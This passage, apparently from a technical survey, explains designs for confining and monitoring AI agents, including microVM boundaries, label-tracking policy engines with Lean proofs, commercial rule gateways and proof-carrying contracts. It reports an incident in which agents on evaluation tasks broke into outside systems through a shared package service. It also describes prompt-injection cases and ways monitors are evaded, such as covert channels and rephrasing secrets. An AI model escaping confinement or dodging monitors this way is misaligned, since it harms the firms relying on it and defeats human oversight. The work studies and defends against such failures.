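The system does not protect anything missing from the person's list, or files more than about 30 folders below a listed folder. It covers only some of the ways in which programs and devices exchange data, and an attacker who controls the kernel can defeat it. It also cannot permit particular destinations, so an office agent that had read the payroll file could not email the finance director through a mail server elsewhere on the network. The agent would apparently also lose contact with its own model if that ran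 on another company's computers. The tests used preset settings, so they do not show whether people choose good ones.

### When another system acts for the agent

A kernel that checks every operation on one computer cannot check what another computer does in response. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces a serious incident in 2026 to this kind of gap. OpenAI was running agents in internal training and evaluations with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The agents could not connect to the internet directly, but a shared service that supplied them with software packages could make outside requests on their behalf. Runs that were supposed to be separate could also leave data for one another on that service. While working on their evaluation tasks, with no outside attacker directing them, the agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained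 administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

According to the position paper, complete mediation was missing because the restriction did not cover the package service's own outgoing requests. Least privilege was missing too, since access meant for fetching packages allowed arbitrary requests. The service was in the same position as GCOS III, the operating system in Anderson's example, which acted for users' programs while the hardware check was suspended. An office mail server might have a similar gap. The component could approve a message to the finance director, and an automatic forwarding rule could then send it outside the firm.

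Some critics conclude from such incidents that a capable enough agent will escape any confinement. The position paper argues that the principles were sound but the boundary failed to cover shared services and indirect routes. This explanation fits the facts of the case, but it leaves engineers with the hard task of finding every service that can act for the agent. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult when confinement depends on large, general-purpose services.

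In another of its cases, an attacker planted text that led a model to include terminal instructions in its answer. A terminal, the window in which people type commands, treats certain sequences of characters as instructions, so it carried them out when it displayed the answer. Displaying the answer was therefore an action with effects of its own, and nothing checked it.

### A boundary with three channels

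*Kairos*, a design from October 2026, puts the boundary around the whole agent. The agent's tools, its memory and every program it starts run inside a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent doesn't have to cooperate, so it can be a closed commercial product. Only three channels lead out:

- The file channel gives the agent access to the user's working folder. Temporary files inside the microVM don't count as outside effects.
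- The network channel sends all traffic through a proxy on the host computer, which decrypts it.
- The control channel carries the user's task in and the agent's answer out.

The monitor runs on the host computer, where all three channels arrive. It receives tool calls, shell commands and scripts as events of the same form, e = (ch, dir, op, obj, v), which gives the channel, direction, operation, file or address, and content. For each outgoing effect eᵢ, the monitor computes δ(σ[..i−1], eᵢ), where σ is the sequence of events. The result is "release", "refuse" or "defer", and it can depend on everything that has crossed the boundary so far.

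The design's three guarantees follow from how effects enter obs(σ), the sequence of effects that outsiders can observe. Every effect passes through the monitor because there is no other channel out. No effect is visible or irreversible until it enters obs(σ), which happens only after the monitor releases it.

The argument is short because it relies almost entirely on the assumption that the three channels are the only ones. The design does not consider an agent that breaks out of the microVM, or one that uses covert channels, such as signalling through the timing of permitted requests. It also lets two kinds of traffic through without holding them: communication with the company that supplies the model, and the agent's answer to the user, which the design treats as harmless text. An attack on the user's terminal like the one above would therefore probably still work.

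### Holding an effect until the evidence is in

*Kairos* defers some decisions because an attack can begin exactly like ordinary work. In the paper's example, an agent setting up a software project reads an online guide with instructions to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many projects use hooks, so refusing them all would block legitimate work, but this one might be malicious. *Cordon* (2026) describes the general problem that an early check can prevent damage, while a later one has more behaviour to judge but may come after an irreversible effect.

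The monitor first applies a written policy. It refuses anything that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as the recipient or the command, came from a trusted source and the recipient may receive the data. It defers everything else. For example, the monitor immediately releases a request that carries only public data to an address from the user's task, but defers the same request if the address came from an incoming email.

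In the example, the monitor defers the hook and writes it to a copy of the folder that only the agent can see. The agent carries on and saves a new version, which runs the hook, and the hook tries to send the user's secret key to a stranger. The policy refuses that request. A second language model, called the oracle, then reviews what happened and discards the hook, which never reached the user's real folder. A person could also serve as the oracle. The oracle can release only what the policy deferred and cannot overturn a refusal.

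This is a practical version of the edit automata that hold an action back and release it later, and it has the same weakness when the agent needs an answer. How the monitor holds an effect depends on its type:

- It stages changes to files by applying them to the copy.
- It stalls a request that changes something elsewhere, such as posting a message, and gives the agent a stand-in reply so that it can continue.
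- It cannot hold a request for information, because the agent needs the real answer. The oracle has to decide before the request goes out. Such requests need checking because the address of a web page can itself contain secret data.

If the office agent wrote a confirmation email using the stand-in reply to a payment, the monitor would have to decide on the payment before releasing the email. The prototype can also hold only one group of effects at a time, so the monitor must decide on that group early if another effect needs to be held. When the monitor refuses a held effect, it discards the staged changes but cannot erase the agent's memory of them, so it has to tell the agent that they never took effect.

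### What the firm can undo, and what waiting costs

Holding actions matters most when nobody can undo their effects. In a travel booking example from *Atomix* (2026), the agent can get a full refund on a flight reservation and cancel a hotel for a fee, but it cannot take back a confirmation email. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that few systems could reverse their own actions, and even fewer could reverse outside effects such as payments and deletions. The office agent's firm might recover a mistaken payment by asking the supplier, but it can't take back salary data once a stranger has read it. The firm should therefore hold emails that might contain salary data, even if it lets small payments go at once.

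*Kairos* reports results on three benchmarks, each of which plants an attacker's instructions in material that the agent reads:

| Benchmark | Attack cases | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the monitor | Tasks completed when nobody attacked, without and with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 629, in four simulated applications | 47.0%, 2.7% | 82.7%, 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 560, in open-ended tasks | 37.8%, 1.7% | 53.3%, 51.7% |
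| AutoDojo | 389, with an attacker that rewrites its text over six rounds | 52.4%, 8.8% | 66.7%, 65.3% |

These figures measure the decisions but don't test the boundary. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so an adapter turned each simulated call into an event, and no microVM was involved. The agents in the table were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, all released in 2024 or 2025. The policy recognises trusted and secret values by matching text, which works only if the agent doesn't disguise them. If it does, the three guarantees still hold, but the monitor may release the wrong things. In the attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo, the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's.

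On AgentDojo, deferral made the monitor far more useful without measurably weakening security. A strict version that refused every doubtful effect stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of the ordinary tasks. CaMeL, an earlier defence that fixes the agent's plan in advance, let through only 0.2% of the attacks but completed 38.0% of the tasks.

Checking takes little time, about 1.9 milliseconds for each file operation and 1.2 for each network request. The oracle's reviews added 17.7% to the number of tokens the models processed on ordinary tasks and 33.6% under attack. The larger problem is that agents work on results that aren't real yet. In AgentDyn's attack cases, the monitored agent completed 37.1% of the users' tasks, compared with 55.5% for an agent with no defence. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, but those with two or more kept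 only 62%. Long jobs are therefore the hardest to run this way, unless the policy can settle most requests immediately.

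## Deciding requests with a verified policy engine

A policy can decide a request immediately only if it has reliable facts. For the office agent's emails, it needs to know whether anything in them came from the payroll file. *Tether*, a November 2026 design by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, tracks this with labels on data and decides each request by applying fixed rules to the labels. The researchers wrote its policy engine in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, so that they could prove properties of the same definitions the engine uses to make decisions.

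### How labels follow data

Labels are ordered by how restrictive they are. In the policy the researchers tested, confidentiality runs from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and integrity is either Trusted or the more restrictive Untrusted. When a program combines data from two sources, the result gets the more restrictive label on each scale, an operation called the join and written ⊔. For example, a document that draws on a payroll file marked (Sensitive, Trusted) and a supplier's email marked (Public, Untrusted) becomes (Sensitive, Untrusted). Denning published the underlying model in 1976.

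The engine's state is S = ⟨T, P, λ⟩. T is the label of the agent's context, meaning everything the model has read during the run. P is the agent's privilege level, either ordinary user or administrator. λ(r) is the label of a file or network address r. (Details such as a file's location and size have labels of their own, since an agent could hide a secret in a file name.) The firm sets the starting labels, and the engine updates the state after each action it allows:

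| Action | Update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read file r | T ← T ⊔ λ(r) | The model may now know anything in r |
| Write to file r | λ(r) ← λ(r) ⊔ T | The new text may contain anything the model knows |
| Copy file r to file d | λ(d) ← λ(r) ⊔ loc(d), where loc(d) is the label on the location of d's folder | The data moves without the model reading it |
| Upload file r | None | A rule checks T and λ(r) before the upload goes out |

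With labels, the engine doesn't have to recognise salary data. Once the office agent has opened the payroll file, T is Sensitive, and everything the agent writes afterwards counts as Sensitive, including a salary table retyped as a conversational paragraph. So far the engine behaves like the two-state automaton, and it also refuses the harmless email about a delivery.

File labels let the policy treat reading data differently from moving it. If the agent copies the payroll file to a backup folder without opening it, T stays at Public and the agent can still email suppliers, but the backup is now Sensitive too. If the firm wiped the agent's context to let it send email again, any notes the agent had saved about salaries would still be restricted, because the labels stay with the files.

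T never falls during a run. Many label systems include declassification, an operation that lowers a label, for cases such as publishing a redacted report. The researchers left it out because their test policy didn't need it.

### From system calls to actions

An agent with a command line acts by running programs, but the rules refer to actions such as reading and copying. *Tether* therefore records the system calls that each command makes on its disposable copy of the file system and translates them into eleven types of action. For every running program, it keeps a list of the files the program has read. If the program then writes to a file, *Tether* treats this as a write if the list is empty, a copy if it contains one file, and a merger if it contains several. Printing to the screen counts as reading every file on the list, because the model will see the output, and sending data over the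 network counts as uploading them all.

This exaggerates what programs do with data. A script that reads one file and writes something unrelated to another counts as having copied the first to the second. No method can always determine the exact flow of data from system calls, so the researchers chose to err toward unnecessary refusals rather than leaks.

Meanwhile, a local proxy holds each outgoing request. It checks each destination's numerical address as well as its name, so a forged name cannot hide the real address. If the policy allows the actions, the system applies the file changes and sends the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

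### The same upload, allowed and then refused

In the paper's example, a company keeps an inventory in a file called servers.csv, labelled Sensitive. The agent may use the inventory for local checks, and it may post a status report, report.txt, to the code-hosting site GitHub. A simplified policy has one rule, which allows an upload only if the file's label is Public. It allows any action that the rule doesn't cover. The agent proposes three commands:

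| Command | Inferred action | Label of report.txt before | Decision | Label of report.txt after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Post report.txt to GitHub | upload(report.txt, GitHub) | Public | Allow | Public |
| 2. Copy servers.csv over report.txt | copy(servers.csv, report.txt) | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3. Post report.txt to GitHub | upload(report.txt, GitHub) | Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

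The first and third commands are identical, so a check based only on the command's text must treat them alike. The agent might also copy the inventory through temporary files before uploading it. Each copy keeps the label, so the same rule blocks the upload however many copies are made. The agent can still upload a report copied from a public template.

The full policy also checks T. If the agent had displayed servers.csv on the screen, T would have become Sensitive, and the policy would have blocked the agent from sending anything to GitHub, even a public file.

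### How the rules combine

The tested policy has 24 rules. Each one names a type of action and a condition, and returns "allow" or "refuse" for actions of that type. Let D be the set of verdicts from all the rules that match a request. The engine then decides as follows:

- If D contains a refusal, it refuses.
- If D contains only "allow", it allows.
- If D is empty, it applies the policy's default.

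One refusal therefore overrides any number of permissions, which is called deny-overrides. If the firm's sales team adds a rule that allows email to a partner company, the payroll rule still blocks sending salaries there. A policy can also "require" another policy, so that both must allow the action, or "grant" another policy's permissions, which apply only when none of its own rules matches.

The tested policy allows requests by default, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default. This matters less because each of the eleven types of action has at least one rule. But many of those rules list what is protected, and a file that matches no labelling rule starts as (Public, Trusted). For example, the agent can upload the payroll file if nobody has labelled it.

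### What the Lean proofs cover

Some of the proofs apply to every policy in the language, whatever labels it uses. They show that adding permissive rules cannot undo an existing refusal, and that rule order makes no difference. If a required policy refuses an action, so does any policy that requires it, regardless of other rules, grants and defaults. A refused action also leaves the state unchanged, so an agent cannot alter labels or gain privileges through failed attempts. The drawback is that the engine, unlike Chinaei's design, keeps no record of what an agent may have learned from a refusal.

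The researchers also proved seven invariants for their own test policy. These hold for runs of any length and for every starting state that meets the stated conditions:

1. If the agent's context contains no Secret data at the start, none ever enters it.
2. Once the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, it cannot raise its privileges.
3. The agent cannot create, change or delete protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
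4. Once the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, it cannot use most of those exceptions either. Only cache files remain open to it.
5. Secret data stays on the local network, and Sensitive data reaches only the local network and the application's own services.
6. No data goes to an address on the block list.
7. If a task comes with a list of permitted addresses, the agent contacts only those, the local network and the application's own services.

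The second and fourth invariants protect against prompt injection. After an agent reads an untrusted web page, it may follow instructions hidden there, but it can no longer take on the administrator role.

Such proofs work by induction, as the first invariant shows. Suppose T is at most Sensitive before an action. Only two of the eleven actions, reading a file and receiving data from the network, can change T. Both join the source's label to T, and the policy refuses both if the source is Secret. The new T is therefore the join of two labels that are at most Sensitive, so it is also at most Sensitive. Since T starts at most Sensitive, it remains so after any number of allowed actions.

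For the first and fifth invariants, the researchers also traced each piece of data from its origin, independently of its label, because a proof about labels alone would mean little if the labels could stop matching the data. A language model wrote the proofs, which is acceptable because Lean checks every step. If the model found no proof, it would look for a sequence of allowed actions that broke the invariant.

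The theorems cover only the eleven abstract actions. If the translation from system calls to those actions misses a copy, data can still leak even though the theorems hold. The researchers tested the translation but did not prove it correct. They generated random chains of file operations and carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, such as an ordinary copy command, a three-stage pipeline or a direct transfer inside the kernel. They then compared the resulting decisions and labels with those the intended actions should have produced.

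Gemini 3.8 Flash also tried to get past the system in ten tasks, half of which were to send out a protected file and half to tamper with one. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time at first and exposed gaps, such as the system's failure to track hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded. Each bypass had a specific cause that an engineer could remove, whereas rewording a reviewing model's prompt may not stop similar attacks. But ten tasks is a small test, and a second model discarded any command the system doesn't cover.

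### Fixed rules compared with a model as judge

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, and LinuxArena, which covers software engineering. In some runs the agent only did its job, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. For comparison, they gave the same runs to Auto Mode, Claude Code's model-based reviewer, running on Claude Sonnet 5. They tested Auto Mode first with its normal instructions, then with the full text of their policy and each task's lists added.

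| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmful runs blocked, LinuxArena | Harmless runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs blocked, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tether* | 199 of 199 | 145 of 145 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto Mode, normal instructions | 173 of 199 | 142 of 145 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Auto Mode, with the policy | 164 of 199 | 143 of 145 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

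Over both benchmarks, the fixed rules blocked all 344 harmful runs and 4.7% of the 1,590 harmless ones. With its normal instructions, Auto Mode blocked 91.6% of the harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. When shown the policy, it blocked 89.2% and 3.5%. It caught slightly fewer harmful runs with the policy because it applied the list of permitted addresses inconsistently. In both set-ups, it missed attacks hidden inside scripts, whose effects don't show on the command line. It could also give different verdicts on the same run.

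On LinuxArena alone, however, the model with the policy missed only two attacks and blocked a third as many harmless runs as the fixed rules did. A firm with similar work might reasonably prefer the model if it cared only about average performance. But the firm would have no assurance that the model would catch the next attack, which may be designed to exploit the model's inconsistency.

The fixed rules blocked 74 harmless runs, some of them with good reason. In 50, the agent had changed a protected file, such as the list of user accounts, although the task didn't ask for it. In 7, it had contacted an address that the task didn't mention. The other 17 blocks are harder to justify. A command that searches the whole disk for a word opens every file, including secret ones, and the engine has to assume that the agent has now read them. If the office agent searched all folders for an invoice number,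 it could no longer email suppliers.

When attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. If one run in a thousand were harmful, a monitor with these results would stop about 47 harmless runs for each harmful one. The people handling the alarms would get used to finding nothing wrong.

### Which runs counted

The perfect score applies only to runs the researchers classed as in scope. They first dropped runs that depended on outside services they couldn't imitate or that they couldn't replay from start to finish. From the rest, they kept runs in which every action ran in the foreground, could be recorded, and was of a kind the system models. This excluded runs that used a database or left a program running in the background.

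They also revised the policy with help from a language model after seeing how it performed on benchmark runs. The rules were the same for every task, but each task had its own labels and lists of permitted files and addresses, based on the description of the legitimate job, not the harmful one. The false-alarm rate could well be higher in a firm whose tasks weren't used to shape the policy.

The runs outside the scope include attacks that no rule about data flow can catch, such as a malicious change to code in a file the agent is allowed to edit, because judging them requires understanding the content. These attacks made up 28.2% of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of the LinuxArena runs, apparently counting only runs that the researchers could replay but had left out of scope. The paper gives no counts for this group, so the percentages cannot be converted into a share of all attacks.

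A further 36.3% and 71.5% involved databases or background programs. The system could stop these by blocking all such operations or asking the user about them, but many ordinary jobs need a database. It already blocks some fast methods of moving data that its tracing cannot follow, such as shared memory. It can decrypt web traffic only for the imitation sites used in the tests, so a firm would need to add a proxy that decrypts the rest.

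### Engines that judge each request alone

Many policy engines keep no state between requests. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), evaluates each request without reference to earlier ones. In the three-command example, a Cedar rule that lets report.txt go to GitHub would allow both uploads, because the second request looks exactly like the first. Nvidia's OpenShell, which restricts the folders and sites an agent can use, has the same limitation. The office firm could still enforce its list of approved suppliers without state, but not its monthly budget.

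AWS extended Cedar in August 2026 with Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier tool calls, by default up to 24 hours back. A Dogwood rule can refuse to upload a file if the log shows that the agent copied it from servers.csv. But the files have no labels, so the rule has to reconstruct the path from the log. A path with two copies needs a second rule, and one with three copies needs a third. If there are m ways of copying a file, covering every chain of up to k copies takes

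m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. With four ways of copying and chains of up to five, that is 1,364, and an agent that makes a sixth copy evades them all. It could also wait 25 hours. A broader rule, against uploading anything written after the agent opened servers.csv, covers chains of any length but also blocks the report made from a public template.

This comparison comes from the designers of the competing system, who wrote the Dogwood rules themselves. They could not run Dogwood on the benchmarks because its sandbox supports only a restricted set of commands. But their count of patterns follows from what the language can express, so it doesn't depend on any experiment.

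### Giving the agent a fixed vocabulary

If an agent can't issue free-form commands, a policy engine doesn't have to predict what such commands will do. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes a design of this kind, called Trinity, for scientific work. The model chooses from a finite list of action types with typed parameters. For the office agent, one type might be "pay", with a supplier, an amount and a purchase-order number. A checker that contains no language model allows or denies the proposed action based on its contents, the user's identity, the session and the labels. If the checker allows it, a trusted adapter turns the proposal into a real tool call.

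Their main theorem is that no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is off the list or that the checker denies. They assume that the checker is deterministic, correctly implemented and impossible to bypass. The theorem follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so the hard part is making them true.

The paper's argument against relying on training has more substance. Instructions and data reach the model in one stream, so even the markers that introduce a system message are tokens that an attacker can type. Any learned method of telling commands from data must therefore use features of the text, which an attacker can imitate. Bhattarai and Vu conclude that some attack text will always have a nonzero chance of getting through. The same applies to a second model that guards the first and reads the same stream. Their proof is only a sketch and doesn't estimate how small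 the probability might be, so it supports only the claim that training offers no guarantee.

Trinity also uses labels for an agent's lasting memory. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that serves a research group learns a scientist's preferred crystallography methods and saves them in shared notes. When another user later asks what the group is working on, the agent reveals the unpublished research, even though nobody has attacked the system. If the notes had a label limiting them to the first scientist, a check would stop them from reaching the second user. Trinity's remaining part keeps the component that reads untrusted material separate from the one that can act.

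Bhattarai and Vu limit their guarantee to authorisation. Trinity won't stop an agent that has permission to send email from sending a harmful one. Compared with *Tether*, Trinity gives up functionality for security, which Anderson's panel was also willing to do. It therefore suits a payments agent better than a coding agent.

### When a label is only probable

The firm may not know which documents contain salaries. It could run a detector over them, or use a redaction tool to remove the figures and then lower the label, but both tools make mistakes. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities of such mistakes to calculate an upper limit on the risk that an action breaks the policy.

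In their example, an agent wants to send an outside service a request that draws on two messages. A classifier puts the probability that the first message is confidential at 0.45 and the second at 0.25. A monitor that turns each probability into a yes or no at 0.50 treats both as harmless and allows the request. The policy, however, forbids the request if either message is confidential. If A and B stand for the two possibilities, then

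0.45 ≤ P(A or B) ≤ 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.

The true value depends on how the two are related. It would be about 0.59 if they were independent, but two messages from one conversation rarely are. The monitor compares the upper limit, 0.70, with a single threshold for the whole run, so it refuses if the threshold is 0.50.

Longer histories need more computation. With n uncertain facts there are 2ⁿ combinations, and finding the exact worst case means solving an optimisation problem of that size. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace this problem with a smaller one that considers the facts only individually and in pairs. Its answer, R′, may overstate the true worst-case risk, R, but never understates it, so if R′ is below the threshold, R is too.

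The individual probabilities come from testing. An engineer tries the redaction tool on examples with known answers and uses the upper end of a confidence interval for its failure rate. If it never fails in 300 trials, the engineer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time. When nobody knows how the failures are related, the upper bounds have to be added together, so fifty redactions in one run could raise the total to 50%. A long-running agent would soon use up its allowance and have most of its requests refused.

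The method also assumes that an attacker cannot influence how often the tools fail. Solko-Breslin and colleagues justify this by saying that the tools might receive only trusted inputs or be robust to manipulation. Neither holds if the agent writes the text that the detector reads, since the agent could rephrase a salary until the detector missed it. The risk bound is then a good guide to the risk from honest mistakes, but it is unreliable if the agent is trying to evade the detector. *Tether*'s context label doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on which files the agent opened, not on what it wrote.

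### AWS Greenlight

In December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a commercial service that checks agents' tool calls against fixed rules. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a speech in which AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, gave the reason for the service. He said that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error. (The figure is 37%, or 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, if errors are independent.) Greenlight doesn't lower that error rate, and it can stop only errors that break a written rule. For example, it would let an agent pay the wrong supplier if that supplier were approved.

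*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a firm sets up Greenlight. A language model drafts rules from the firm's procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Automated reasoning, which uses logic to establish what follows from a set of rules, then checks the draft for contradictions and for ways the agent could access things it shouldn't. Before approving a proposed change, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. The finished rules go to a gateway or a sandbox outside the agent's software. Early users include LoanLogics, a mortgage-audit company that has to follow thousands of lenders' policies.

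The gateway is an existing AWS product. According to its documentation, AWS checks each request against rules written in Cedar before the agent gets access to a tool. AWS explains on its security blog that once a firm attaches a policy, the gateway blocks everything the policy doesn't allow. This applies only to tool traffic that goes through the gateway.

Other products already enforced rules outside the agent, so Greenlight is new mainly in that it checks the rules. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) quotes the analyst Frank Dickson as saying that Greenlight searches all the orders in which an agent might call its tools for any that break a rule. It also looks for permissions that are dangerous only in combination, such as reading the payroll file and sending external email.

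The documentation, as Dickson describes it, attaches conditions to the promise in AWS's announcement that agents will always stay within their boundaries. The analysis assumes that each tool correctly reports what it did, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling, and some checks end without an answer. The permission check covers only the gateway that the firm names, so the agent may still have access to a different one.

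The Strands Box sandbox uses Dogwood as its rule engine. Unless AWS has added labels to Dogwood, the office firm would still face the copied-file problem if it chose this sandbox. It would have to write a separate pattern for each chain of copies that might contain salaries, or block every upload of a file written after the agent opened the payroll.

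## Requiring a proof with every action

A policy engine has to work out for itself whether to allow each request, so it can only use rules that a program can decide quickly. Another approach requires the agent to submit, with each request, a formal proof that the action will follow the rules. The trusted component only checks the proof, so it can stay small even when the reasoning is long and difficult.

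### Why the agent can do the hard part

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Formal proofs can also be extremely hard to find but much easier to check. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, but a checker only has to go through the steps it receives. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of a checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics. The checker is 300 lines of Python and can check proofs from any area of mainstream mathematics.

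A sound checker will never accept a proof of a false statement, even if a hostile agent submits it. The firm therefore doesn't have to trust the agent, or any other model that helps it find proofs, but it does have to trust the checker and make sure that the agent is proving the right statement.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from work on operating systems in the 1990s. Developers often wanted their applications to install packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application needs. A filter runs fastest inside the kernel, but a faulty or malicious one there could damage the whole system. Checking every memory access while the filter ran was safe but slow. The kernel could instead accept only filters signed by trusted programmers, which avoided the slowdown but didn't protect against those programmers' mistakes.

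*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed that the application supply a proof with the filter. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy. When a filter arrives, the kernel derives a verification condition from the filter's machine code. This is a logical statement that, if true, guarantees that the code obeys the policy. The kernel then checks that the attached proof establishes this statement. If it does, the filter can run without further checks.

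In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each user's process has a tag and a data word. A process may install code that changes its own data word, but only if the tag is not zero. Suppose the code reads the tag, jumps to the end if it is zero, and otherwise writes to the data word. Apart from permission to read the tag, the verification condition is:

tag ≠ 0 ⇒ the data word is writable

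The arrow means "implies". The policy grants exactly this condition, so the proof is short. If the programmer leaves out the jump, the code writes to the data word whatever the tag is, and the condition becomes "the data word is writable". That doesn't follow from the policy, so the programmer cannot prove it.

Changing the code or the proof doesn't help an attacker. Either the proof no longer fits the code and the kernel rejects both, or it still fits and the code is still safe. The kernel checked each filter's proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than any other safe filters that Necula and Lee knew of.

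Producing the proofs was the main obstacle. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applied the method to assembly code that had to respect the data types of a higher-level language. Someone has to supply an invariant for every loop in such code, a statement that stays true on each pass through the loop, and finding a suitable one is very difficult in general. Necula doubted that proving programs safe in this way would work for programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers would instead produce a proof as they translated the code.

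### Provable contracts and gatekeepers

Tegmark and Omohundro extended the idea from programs to physical machines. Under a provable contract, secure hardware checks that an action complies with a formal specification before carrying it out. A DNA synthesis machine would not start without a proof that the order was safe, and a data centre's processors would not run an AI program without a proof that it met their requirements. They call such equipment provably compliant hardware. Other contracts would govern changes to the contracts, for instance by requiring a vote.

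They expected AI to remove Necula's obstacle by finding the proofs, while people kept control of the specifications. Some of their specifications are easy to write, such as "nobody can log in without valid credentials". "This DNA is safe for humans" is much harder, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells, and a proof needs a source for those facts.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes a world model among the parts that a safe system needs. The world model describes what would happen as a result of each AI output. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the output meets the specification according to the model. The verifier, often called a gatekeeper in this role, must approve each output before it takes effect. It can supply a proof or an upper limit on the probability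 of harm.

Such a guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, an AI that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps. The verifier may therefore have to approve the AI for a limited period at a time.

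One objection is that nobody can model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI capable of carrying out elaborate and dangerous plans would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. But the AI's predictions could come from a neural network that nobody can read, and they doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. A better reply is that the model doesn't have to predict what people will do. It can list everything a person might do, without estimating how likely each action is, and the verifier then has to show that the output is safe in every case.

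By late 2026 engineers had built small parts of these programmes, nearly all in software. Language models can now find many formal proofs, including those for *Tether*'s policy engine, so finding proofs is a much smaller obstacle than it was in the 1990s. Some prototypes let an AI's output leave a sandbox only with a Lean proof that it meets a specification, and AI provers have completed parts of proofs about existing cryptographic code. Gatekeepers for medicine or the climate are still proposals, as are processors that refuse to run uncertified programs.

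Requiring proofs is more manageable for an agent's tool calls, because the world model only has to describe what a few tools can do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) presents a detailed design of this kind.

### The parts of a contract

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent, which might favour hotels that pay the agency a commission. Both sides agree on a formal contract. The agent then works inside the Airlock, a sandbox that also contains the enforcement component. The agent can act only by calling the contract's tools. Anyone can host the Airlock, because both sides can verify which software it is running before they sign.

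The contract has the following parts:

| Part | Purpose | In the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| State, s | Records everything relevant to the contract | Money committed, bookings, hotel ratings, who has received the passport, visa status, time |
| Clauses, C(s) | Must be true at every instant | At most 2,000 euros committed, including fees; passport sent only to the consulate; every booked hotel rated at least 7 out of 10 |
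| View, View(s) | The part of the state that the agent can see | Everything except the contents of the passport |
| Tools | The agent's possible actions | Rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport, settle |
| Control step | Runs automatically between the agent's calls | Starts the contract, and ends it with a refund if the visa is refused or 30 days pass |
| Inactivity test | Determines whether the contract is in force | True before the contract starts and after it closes |

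Each tool comes with a model of its effects, a relation D(i, s, s′) that holds if calling the tool with input i in state s could produce state s′ at any point during the call. The model has to cover failures, half-finished operations, every reply an outside service might give, and changes unrelated to the agent, such as new mail arriving. It may also include outcomes that never happen, which makes some safe calls impossible to prove safe but doesn't let unsafe ones through.

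### What the agent has to prove

The statement that the agent must prove is called the obligation. It is easiest to build up in two stages. A call with input i is admissible in state s if

Adm(i, s) = ∃s′ D(i, s, s′) ∧ ∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′))

Here ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for all" and ∧ means "and". The second half requires every state that could arise during the call to satisfy the clauses. The first half requires the model to cover the call. Without it, the agent could make a call that the model has no information about, since "every possible result is acceptable" is trivially true when the model lists no results.

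The agent knows only its view v, so it has to prove the call admissible in every state that could look like v:

Obl(i, v) = ∀s (View(s) = v ∧ C(s) ⇒ Adm(i, s))

The formula covers only states in which the contract is active. It lets the agent assume that the clauses hold now, because the Airlock has kept them true so far.

Suppose the agent has committed 900 of the 2,000 euros and wants to book another room in a hotel with a high enough rating. The booking tool takes a cap q, the most that the hotel may charge including fees. If b is the total committed so far, the model allows the total during the call to be either b, as before, or b + q. The budget part of the obligation therefore reduces to b + q ≤ 2,000:

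| Cap on the booking | Possible totals during the call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 260 euros | 900 or 1,160 euros | Both are within the budget, so the agent can prove the call safe |
| 1,150 euros | 900 or 2,050 euros | One exceeds the budget, so no valid proof exists |

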